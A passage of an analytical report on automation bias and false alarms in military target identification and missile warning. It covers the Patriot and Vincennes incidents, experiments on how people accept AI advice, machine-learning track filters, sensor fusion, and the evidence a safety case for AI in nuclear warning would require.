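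The three officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the report might have been "pivotal". Crowe thought that was unlikely, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and this one was heading for the ship and not answering. A climb would not have proved the aircraft harmless, but without the Mode II reply and the reported descent, Rogers would have lacked two of his strongest reasons for thinking it was a fighter making an attack. Although he doubted that the report changed the outcome, Crowe recommended showing on the main screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

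### How a Tornado became a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 war, its crews had orders to defend against ballistic missiles. Shooting down aircraft was not generally their task, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions.

Late on 22 March, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria when it started its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for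 an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The broad criteria, like a low alarm threshold, made the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The lack of an IFF reply seemed to confirm the classification, since a missile does not carry a transponder, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not reply either. Investigators concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could query it in Mode 4, an encrypted military mode, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing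 codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would not have saved this aircraft if the power failure disabled the whole transponder.

The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew had no direct link to its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore knew little about which friendly aircraft were nearby.

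The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew followed the rules in force, and their commanders had made trust in the display part of the procedure, so it would be misleading to attribute the shooting to one crew's lapse of attention.

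*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful because transponders will sometimes fail, and a safe system has to allow for that.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

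Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. The following week, another Patriot battery shot down the US Navy F/A-18. The Register (2004) reported that its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It found that in the two shootdowns, the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. This is strange because a ballistic missile usually flies much faster than a returning jet and on a very different path. The board's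 public summary does not explain the mistake, stating only that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes".

The public record does not show what the Patriot batteries recorded. The British investigators had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel, but their summary mentions no recording from the battery. The science board received a briefing on the data sources available for the friendly-fire incidents, so some data existed, but the board's full report is classified. Outsiders therefore have no Patriot timeline comparable to Fogarty's for the Vincennes, and cannot tell when the false classification first appeared on a screen or whether anyone in the crew questioned it.

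The board did publish figures that help explain how a system that was seldom wrong could still be dangerous. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all with success or probable success. Two friendly aircraft were lost, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But if the missiles and these two aircraft are counted together, 2 of the 11 targets were friendly, or 18%. As with missile warning, real threats were so rare that even a few misclassifications made up a large share of the targets.

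The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Patriot's designers had made its operation largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, crews faced few missiles among many friendly aircraft, so they needed to work harder to tell them apart. The board also found that the Mode 4 IFF system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. More human control would not fix that system, and an operator who relied only on its output might make the same mistake as the computer.

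### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Aircraft can also be misidentified without automatic classification, as a friendly-fire incident in 2026 shows. On 1 March, during Iranian attacks on Kuwait, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. Early reports attributed the losses to surface-to-air missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) later relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait shortly before, and a source told the newspaper that the Kuwaiti forces were already on edge.

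If the account is right, a trained pilot made the same misidentification three times. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with initial reports. Central Command opened an investigation, but no final findings appear to be public as of early December 2026. It is therefore unclear what the pilot saw, what his instruments showed and whether ground controllers had told him the aircraft were hostile.

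*F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports a later case. Central Command's preliminary finding is that an American aircraft wrongly targeted an F-16 on 4 December, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. The F-16's pilot ejected and survived. Like the Kuwaiti incident, this mistake happened just after real attacks, when people have good reason to expect another.

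### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

Accidents cannot show how often people make either error, because nobody investigates the many occasions when they judge correctly. Experiments can measure these rates, although in much calmer conditions.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

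In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The experimenters also varied at random whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge of AI and familiarity with it, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while greater knowledge makes them more careful. People who got every practice round wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25% of the time,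 compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

These figures are not strictly rates of automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to anyone who claimed to know more.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. They rejected correct advice in 44.4%, compared with 45.1% for the civilians.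 On these figures, military training seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but it doesn't seem to stop them rejecting correct advice.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are doubtful, however. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice, about half of them with a contradiction. The published total is 516, so the count seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the real rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower than 44%.

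The result for automation bias is stronger. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, their model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The model adjusted for age, sex, background in AI and skill in the practice rounds. Adjusting for skill matters because the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians only 52%. The comparison is still weakened because the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets were volunteers who earned a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it.

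The experiment is also a poor guide to how a Patriot crew would behave. The cadets faced no danger, and they could not make an error of omission, such as overlooking a threat because the machine raised no alarm. The advice was wrong in half of the conditions that included it, but a fielded system is usually right, and its operators know it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has watched a display be right for weeks may therefore accept its first serious mistake more readily than these cadets accepted wrong advice.

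## Machine learning in American and Chinese missile warning

The West Point cadets could check the AI's advice against a picture of the aircraft. Missile-warning crews may not always be able to make such a check, because software can sort detections before anyone looks at them. The US Space Force chose a machine-learning project of this kind for funding in 2022, and in September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for something much more ambitious. Chinese military researchers are working on similar methods, but outsiders know little about what China's forces use.

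### Northrop Grumman's filter for false tracks

A track is a series of detections that software has linked into the path of one object. Many of the tracks in an infrared warning system are not missiles, and operators have to sort them. In 2022, Anita McCorvey and her team at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, proposed using machine learning to remove most of the false tracks. They won an internal competition with more than 80 entries. Kane likened the idea to a spam filter in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The contractor Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System, and the project had a budget of $5.4 million.

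Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). These figures imply only five or six real events a month, but one squadron reported 2,700 launches during 2024, or about 225 a month. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have increased the number of launches, but probably not fortyfold, so the figures may count different things. The ratio of 1,200 to 1 is better treated as a rough guide to the false alarm problem operators face than as a measured base rate.

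In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software cut the false ones by 80% without discarding any real events. At the published ratio of 1,200 false tracks for each real one, that would leave operators with 240. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* repeats the figure, but Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives a cut of 70%, which would leave 360.

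The software lost no real events, but Sodders does not say how many the study included, and the result is more reassuring if there were many. If the tracks had the same 1,200-to-1 mix, only about 83 were real, and a filter that wrongly discarded one real missile in 30 would still have a 6% chance of keeping all 83. If the study included 10,000 real tracks, the same result would suggest a loss rate below about 1 in 3,000. The developers also used archived tracks, so their data could not include a launch that the older system had failed to track at all.

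It is also unclear whether operators will see tracks that the software judges to be false. Space Systems Command wanted operators to see fewer false events. But John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would still show doubtful tracks, with an indication that they did not seem to be real missiles. Hiding these tracks would save operators more work, but they could not catch a real missile that the software had wrongly discarded. If the tracks are shown, operators can correct such mistakes, though they may stop checking a label that has been right thousands of times.

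The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by early 2025. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that it did. Meanwhile, the Space Force has begun to replace the ground system for which Northrop Grumman designed the filter. The new system is called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025, according to Space Operations Command.

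A different company, SciTec, wrote that software. SciTec (2025) says the software uses AI and machine learning throughout and makes the warning system much more sensitive, so crews can detect fainter threats sooner and track them for longer. Space Systems Command also promises better accuracy in its own notice. Neither gives a false-alarm rate or mentions Northrop Grumman's filter. The filter may be running in the older ground system, or the Space Force may have dropped it in favour of FORGE. The Space Force probably still needs something like it because, as Stengel told C4ISRNET, more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

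The 11th Squadron's centre handles theatre events. Sodders says in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that by early 2027 FORGE should also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which runs the round-the-clock national warning mission. If that schedule holds, crews will have had more than a year to find faults in the software in theatre warning, where a false alarm does less harm, before the national mission depends on it.

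### The Pentagon's request for a five-second answer

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a system that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geographical data and classified intelligence reports. The request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, had a deadline of 24 September 2026. DIU says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, follow emerging threats and keep their models of those threats current.

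The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It must normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but up to 5 gigabytes, around 200 times as much, in a burst. Crews of about six people faced such a surge when Iran attacked Israel in April 2024 and the missile alarms in American operations centres rang 300 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

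DIU wants each alert to carry a confidence score, and the software to show the reasoning behind its outputs and the data they came from. The alerts must support three ways of working, which DIU does not define. Usually, an analyst "in the loop" approves each step, a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and an automated workflow proceeds without either. The software must also send its output directly to other machines to drive automated command and control.

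It could therefore become part of a system that directs weapons. DIU did not specify which decisions a machine might make by itself. Military Times links growing interest in AI for missile defence to the shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use the few they have.

The time limit alone does not rule out human review. In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, about three minutes pass between the first detection and the crews' assessment. Five seconds of computing would leave nearly all of that time for people. Crews facing short-range missiles have less time, so the pressure to choose the automated option would be stronger.

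DIU set precise limits for speed and data volume but none for false alarms or missed detections. Bidders must document their algorithms and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. Showing that they can validate a model on representative operational cases is optional, a "differentiator" that would make a bid more attractive. The purchase is at an early stage, and DIU may set accuracy targets later. Until it does, bidders have a clearer incentive to make their software fast than reliable. No award appears to be public as of early December 2026.

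### One detection, from heat source to alert

The details of working systems are secret, but software of this kind would probably handle a detection in roughly this way:

1. An infrared satellite scans the Earth, and the software marks a few pixels that are brighter than their surroundings as a candidate heat source.
2. It measures features of the candidate, such as its brightness, its size and how both change over time.
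3. A classifier, a program that has learned from past examples, compares these features with those of missiles and other heat sources. It removes obvious mismatches, such as a gas flare that burns steadily in one place.
4. The software links the remaining candidates from successive scans into a track, from which it estimates speed, heading and altitude.
5. A second classifier examines the whole track and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a real missile.
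6. If the score is above a threshold, an operator or another machine receives an alert.

Academic work on the first few steps is called infrared small-target detection, because a distant object may fill only a few pixels. Researchers commonly test their programs on public collections of still images, some with artificial targets inserted into real backgrounds. They often report false alarms as the share of all pixels that the program wrongly marks as targets.

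A program can do very well on this measure and still be far from usable for warning. One that wrongly marks 10 pixels in every million would average less than one wrong pixel in a test image of 256 by 256 pixels. But with a satellite sensor that has four million pixels and takes an image every ten seconds, it would mark 40 wrong pixels per image, or about 350,000 a day. Linking detections into tracks would remove most of these, since random noise seldom moves like a missile. A reflection that drifts steadily across a cloud is harder to remove, and tests on still images cannot measure how many such false tracks would remain.

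### What a score of 0.99 means

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 99% of the tracks scored near 0.99 are real missiles. Training does not guarantee this, and neural networks, the most common kind of classifier for images, often give scores too close to 0 or 1. Even well-calibrated scores stop being accurate when the mix of real and false tracks changes.

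Because real missiles are rare, engineers may train a classifier on a mix that contains more of them than it will meet in use. Suppose half the tracks in training are real, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the track is a missile. In use, there are 1,200 false tracks for every real one, so the odds have to be divided by 1,200:

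99 ÷ 1,200 = 0.0825, which is a probability of 0.0825 ÷ 1.0825, or about 7.6%.

More than 90% of tracks scoring 0.99 would be false. A track would need a score of about 0.99999 to be 99% likely to be a missile.

Engineers can correct for this if they know the actual mix of real and false tracks, and they can check the correction on new data. That is feasible for missile launches because they happen every day and analysts can usually identify them afterwards. The correction would still need to change with events. On a night when hundreds of missiles are in the air, real tracks might be as common as false ones, and the original 0.99 would be about right.

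Engineers can use experience to test a score for whether a missile is present. A score for whether the missile is part of an attack on the United States is much harder to calibrate, because there are no past attacks to check it against and it depends on assumptions about an enemy's behaviour. An officer who sees an alert reading "0.99" needs to know which of the two the number refers to.

### New missiles, new sensors and decoys

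A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but fail badly on a rare type of missile. If one in 500 real missile tracks came from a new type, the classifier could miss all of that type and still catch 99.8% of missiles.

Stengel acknowledged to C4ISRNET that developers have to add new or modified weapons to the training data as countries introduce them. Until they do, the classifier has few or no examples of those weapons. A classifier with only two categories must put an unfamiliar object in one of them, and it may do so with a high score, because the score does not measure whether the training data included anything similar. A filter might therefore discard the first launch of a new weapon, which analysts would particularly want to see.

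Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Some glide and manoeuvre after their engines burn out, so crews may lose track of them after the boost phase and find them again later. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*, warns that current warning satellites do not easily detect, identify or track them. Partly in response, the Pentagon's Space Development Agency plans to put at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit.

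Those satellites should help, but they will also change the data. A classifier trained on images from far above the Earth would have to handle closer views, different angles and a faster-moving background. Older sources of data are also disappearing. In September 2026, the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Engineers would need to retest a classifier after such changes, even if the missiles were the same.

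Later in its flight, a missile can release light decoys alongside its warhead. Because there is no air in space to slow them, the decoys follow the same path as the warhead, and speed and altitude no longer help to tell them apart. Combat Forces Command, part of the Space Force, has accepted a radar in Alaska designed to distinguish lethal from non-lethal objects. Decoys can mislead defenders about how many warheads are coming and which objects to intercept, but they do not usually make a peaceful launch look like an attack, since the missile that carries them is real.

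Unlike sunlight, an opponent can adapt to a classifier. Good results against the decoys in past tests are therefore limited evidence of how the classifier would handle decoys that an enemy designed to defeat it.

As a precaution, engineers can make the software pass anything unlike its training data to a person. As with any alarm threshold, a more cautious setting also sends the operator more harmless oddities. Engineers can also add simulated launches to the training data, and DIU counts the ability to do so in a bidder's favour. Simulation can supply thousands of examples of a rare event, but only if someone thought to simulate it. A designer could easily leave out something like the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983.

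### Chinese research on sensor fusion

China now has both large warning radars and infrared satellites, so it could require dual phenomenology before a nuclear response. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, Richter and Tom (2026) argue that it probably does not. The US Department of Defense believes that China's warning system is meant to enable a counterstrike before an enemy's first warheads explode. If so, a false alarm in the Chinese system could do as much harm as one in the American system.

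Chinese military publications emphasize fast response and rarely mention false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. When Chinese researchers do address false alarms, they mostly propose technical fixes, such as combining several radar scans or identifying natural sources that cause false detections by infrared satellites.

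Researchers connected with the Korla Missile Test Complex in Xinjiang have designed a system to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by combining data from several sensors. Other researchers with military affiliations have used AI to turn measurements from different sensors into a single output. Richter and Tom warn that such a "fused verdict" can make it harder to trace a detection back to the sensor that produced it. Under time pressure, an officer might trust a single high-confidence verdict instead of checking whether two physically different systems had each detected a missile.

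For example, suppose the software treats a missile and a false alarm as equally likely before it sees any data. The satellite data then favour a missile by 10,000 to 1, while the radar data favour a false alarm by 10 to 1. If the software multiplies these odds, it gets 1,000 to 1 in favour of a missile, or a fused score of 0.999. An officer who saw only that score would not know that the radar data favoured a false alarm. Under a strict rule of dual phenomenology, the same data would not count as confirmation.

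Richter and Tom accept that fusion research does not prove that there is no dual-phenomenology rule, and that outsiders cannot judge the matter with high confidence. They also report signs of caution. A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation, and Xi Jinping and President Biden both affirmed in 2024 that humans should remain in control of nuclear decisions.

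Chinese research papers are better evidence of what Chinese engineers are interested in than of what Chinese officers must do. The papers are about engineering, and a rule for confirming a nuclear attack would probably be secret. American sources could mislead a reader in the same way. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* describes how FORGE can match a satellite detection with ground radar and will take in data from more kinds of sensor, but it never mentions dual phenomenology, which the Space Force requires for strategic warning. China could have a similar rule that its researchers do not discuss.

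The warning about fused verdicts also applies to the United States, since DIU is asking for the same kind of software. Its demand for provenance partly addresses the problem. An officer could see from a list of the sensors behind an alert that the radar had contributed data, but not that its data conflicted with the other sensors' data. To show the conflict, the software would have to assess each sensor's data separately and keep the results.

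### When both sensors make the same mistake

Even separate assessments offer little protection if they tend to be wrong at the same time. In the hypothetical warning system described earlier, about 21% of confirmed alarms are real if the radar confirms 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. If the two systems share a source of error, the radar will confirm more of those false alarms. In each row of this table, the radar confirms 99% of real attacks.

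| False alarms that the radar wrongly confirms | Average time between confirmed false alarms | Share of confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 270 years | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 27 years | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.7 years | 0.3% |
| All | 3 months | 0.03% |

Even a rare shared error can make confirmed alarms much less reliable. Suppose the radar is wrong independently in 1 case in 1,000, but 1 in 100 satellite false alarms has a cause that always produces a false alarm on the radar too. The share of confirmed alarms that are real then falls from 21% to about 2.4%. Engineers could easily overlook such a cause, because at these rates it would appear only about once in 27 years.

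Sunlight on a cloud should not deceive both infrared and radar, but machine learning could make their errors more likely to coincide when it processes the sensor data. If engineers train both classifiers on the same wrongly labelled examples, both may learn the same mistake. The software might also use the satellite's report to aim the radar and then accept a weaker echo there than it would elsewhere. A fault in shared software could affect both sets of data, much as in 1979, when exercise data reached three command centres through the same computers.

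Fusion is still useful because comparing sensors can reveal a faulty one. If a satellite reports a missile and radar detects nothing where the missile should be, the software can lower the score. If one satellite's data repeatedly conflict with data from several others viewing the same area, that satellite's data are probably wrong. After 1983, Soviet engineers began checking their warning data against a satellite with a different view of the clouds. Richter and Tom agree that fusion can limit the effect of one sensor's errors and keep a system working if a sensor fails. Software can make these comparisons in seconds, while a crew would need much of its few minutes to make them by hand.

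Fusing sensor data works when the sensors make different mistakes, but if they make the same mistake, their agreement raises the fused score. Designers could show each sensor's score beside the fused one and alert the crew when the scores conflict, which would keep the benefit of comparison without hiding the evidence. Richter and Tom would regard separate assessments for each type of sensor as a sign that China was practising dual phenomenology. The crew would still need time to read the separate scores, and in the first minutes of an attack an officer might look only at the fused one.

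## What a safety case for AI in nuclear warning would have to show

Someone has to decide whether software that filters or fuses warning data is safe enough before it goes into service. The United States does not appear to have a published standard for deciding this about AI in nuclear warning. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposes how the government could create one.

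### Who would assess the software

Five bodies would write the guidance together: the Pentagon's main policy office, its office for nuclear deterrence policy, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. DARPA and the digital office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials that endorses requirements for nuclear forces and currently has no members representing AI expertise.

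The assessors would test three things:

- how often a model confidently presents false information, using data like those it would meet in service
- how operators work with it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks, such as tampering with the training data

Testing tired operators would be especially useful because participants in the published experiments on AI advice faced no danger. The test for false information fits chatbots better than missile warning. A classifier that scores heat sources does not write text, and its equivalent mistake is giving sunlight a high score. The Federation sets no limit on false alarms or missed detections.

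The proposal is also vague about timing and authority. It calls for AI specialists to influence decisions early and for officials to complete a risk assessment when they consider adding AI to a nuclear system. But it does not specify whether a later software update would need a new assessment, and it gives nobody explicit power to stop deployment. The council could presumably refuse to endorse a requirement, but it would have difficulty halting an update that caused more false alarms.

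Strategic Command may already have some power to block AI software that fails an assessment. According to Hayes, its 2011 instruction SI 534-16 required the command to certify satellite data for use in strategic and theatre warning. A separate office kept "strict control" of the system's design and procedures, partly through boards that reviewed changes. If these arrangements still exist, the command could refuse to certify such software. But it would then be judging software that it also wants to use, so an independent assessor would be better.

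### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for military equipment. Its general rules are in Defence Standard 00-56, whose 2007 issue tied each safety case to a particular use in a particular environment. JSP 936, the ministry's November 2024 policy on dependable AI, adds further requirements, including that senior officers be responsible for its use.

A risk assessment under the Federation's framework can end with a list of dangers and test results. A safety case differs mainly in that engineers must also explain why those results are good enough. If a classifier recognises 98% of missiles in a test, they must show that the test resembles real use and that missing the other 2% is acceptable.

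In British military aviation, named officers called duty holders are personally accountable for risks to life, and they must halt flying if they can't justify those risks. It is less clear how this rule would work for nuclear warning, where the harm would come through a leader's decision rather than directly from the equipment. But the principle that a named person must accept the safety case before anyone uses the system would be easy to apply.

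### A sample safety case

A claim that the software "is safe" would be impossible to test. Engineers could make a narrower claim:

*In peacetime, with its sensors working normally, software that filters and scores infrared detections for strategic warning will cause fewer than one false threat assessment conference per decade. It will discard no more real missiles than the system it replaces. Radar confirmation will remain compulsory, and officers will be able to see the tracks that the software rejects.*

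One conference per decade is a demanding limit. NORAD held six from 1977 to 1983, though computer errors did not cause all of them. The claim does not cover using the software in wartime, for theatre warning or to recommend a response, so those uses would need another safety case.

The engineers would have to support at least six smaller claims.

| What engineers must show | Evidence they need | Does it exist? |
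|---|---|---|
| **Missed detections:** the software discards no more real missiles than the old system | Results from thousands of real launches, including faint and unusual ones | Probably for common launches, but not for a mass attack |
| **False alarms:** it causes fewer than one false conference per decade | Decades of use, or a convincing argument from shorter tests | No |
| **Unfamiliar conditions:** it passes strange detections to a person | Tests on missile types and backgrounds that developers left out of training | Engineers could produce it, but none appears to be public |
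| **Deception:** an enemy cannot easily hide an attack or fake one | Attempts by an independent team that knows how the software works | No public results |
| **Sensor failure:** it flags missing or corrupt data | Tests in which engineers disable or corrupt sensors, singly and together | Engineers could produce most of it |
| **Disagreement:** officers reject wrong outputs in the time available | Trials with real crews under stress, using rare errors | Very little |

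Some of the evidence may be secret. For example, SI 534-16 describes ten measures of how well theatre warning performs, but the released copy leaves them out.

A safety case would also have to define "working normally" precisely. Hayes reports that Strategic Command rated a type of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75% of the threat area. A case that assumed only a green rating would therefore allow up to a quarter of the area to go unwatched by that type of sensor.

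The engineers would also need to explain what happens if the AI itself fails. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that warning systems must still work without AI. SI 534-16 contained an older fallback, in which crews at the sensors would read their data aloud to the Missile Warning Center if data lines or computers failed. Crews would need to practice the fallback for an AI filter regularly. If the filter normally removed 80% of false tracks, a crew that lost it would face five times as many false tracks, perhaps after years of not having to sort them.

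### Thirty years without a false alarm

The claim about false alarms is the hardest to support with test results. Suppose false alarms occur independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of having none in *T* years is

e^(−rT).

If false alarms occur independently at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). This chance is about 5% when *r* equals 3/*T*, so after *T* years without a false alarm, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/*T*. To show that the rate is below one per decade, or 0.1 a year, they need 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 years without a false alarm. If one occurs during the test, they need about 47 years in total.

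| Rate that engineers want to rule out | Years needed with no false alarm | Years needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 3 | 4.7 |
| One a decade | 30 | 47 |
| One a century | 300 | 474 |

Shorter tests are weak evidence. A system that averages one false alarm a decade still has a 37% chance of getting through ten years without any. Even a system that averages one a century has a 26% chance of failing the longer test by producing at least one false alarm in 30 years. The software and sensors would also change many times in 30 years, and each important change would raise doubts about whether the earlier results still applied.

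A system can have a serious fault despite a long clean record. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that it had missed serious dangers. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

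The same arithmetic makes claims about frequent events much easier to support. If engineers test *n* independent cases and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. If new software had kept all of the roughly 2,700 launches that an American squadron reported in 2024, its chance of discarding a similar launch would probably be below 1 in 900. Engineers could infer little from this about launches unlike those in the sample, or about missiles that nobody detected.

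Engineers might avoid the 30-year wait by breaking the false-alarm claim into parts. In the earlier invented example, the satellites produce 3.65 false alarms a year and the radar wrongly confirms one in a thousand. Engineers could measure the satellites' false-alarm rate fairly quickly. But to show that the radar's error rate was below one in a thousand, they would need 3,000 false satellite alarms with no radar confirmation. Collecting that many would take more than 800 years.

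They could get 3,000 cases within weeks by including the much more common false tracks that fall below the alarm threshold. But they would have to argue that the radar processes these weak false tracks in the same way as the rare ones that look like an attack. If the two kinds of sensor share a source of error, that argument might fail for the tracks that look like an attack.

### What replayed data and simulations can add

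Engineers can run new software on old sensor recordings to see what it would have reported. Ten years of recordings would let them test it on ten years of clouds, sunlight and real launches in much less time, and repeat the test after every update. The Defense Support Program satellites operated from 1970 to 2026, so a complete archive of their data could in principle cover several decades.

Years of recorded sensor data would count in full only if the old sensors behaved like the new ones. The recordings would also have to contain the raw data, since processed data might omit a launch that the older software had discarded. Developers could not train or adjust the software on the recordings used to test it, because good results might then not carry over to new data. An independent assessor could keep some recordings secret for the final test.

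Replay works best if the software always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, call such systems deterministic and note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A trained neural network can be deterministic without being transparent, so engineers could reproduce a mistake exactly and still not understand why the network made it.

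Simulations can supply what the recordings lack, such as a mass attack or the failure of several sensors at once. If the software caught all of 3,000 simulated attacks, engineers could put its chance of missing an attack below one in a thousand, but only for attacks like the ones they had simulated, and an enemy might choose a different kind.

Human reactions are harder to simulate. Shanahan writes that no current model can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. Under the statistical rule, showing that crews accept fewer than 5% of the software's serious errors would take about 60 trials, each containing an error that the crew rejected. If only one alert in a hundred contained an error, so that crews did not come to expect them, the exercise would need about 6,000 alerts.

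Assessors could reduce that burden by inserting errors more often, but crews might then become more suspicious than they would be in service. It would be reasonable to use both kinds of exercise, with frequent errors to test whether crews can recognise a mistake and rare ones to test whether they still look for mistakes.

### Faulty sensors and extra minutes

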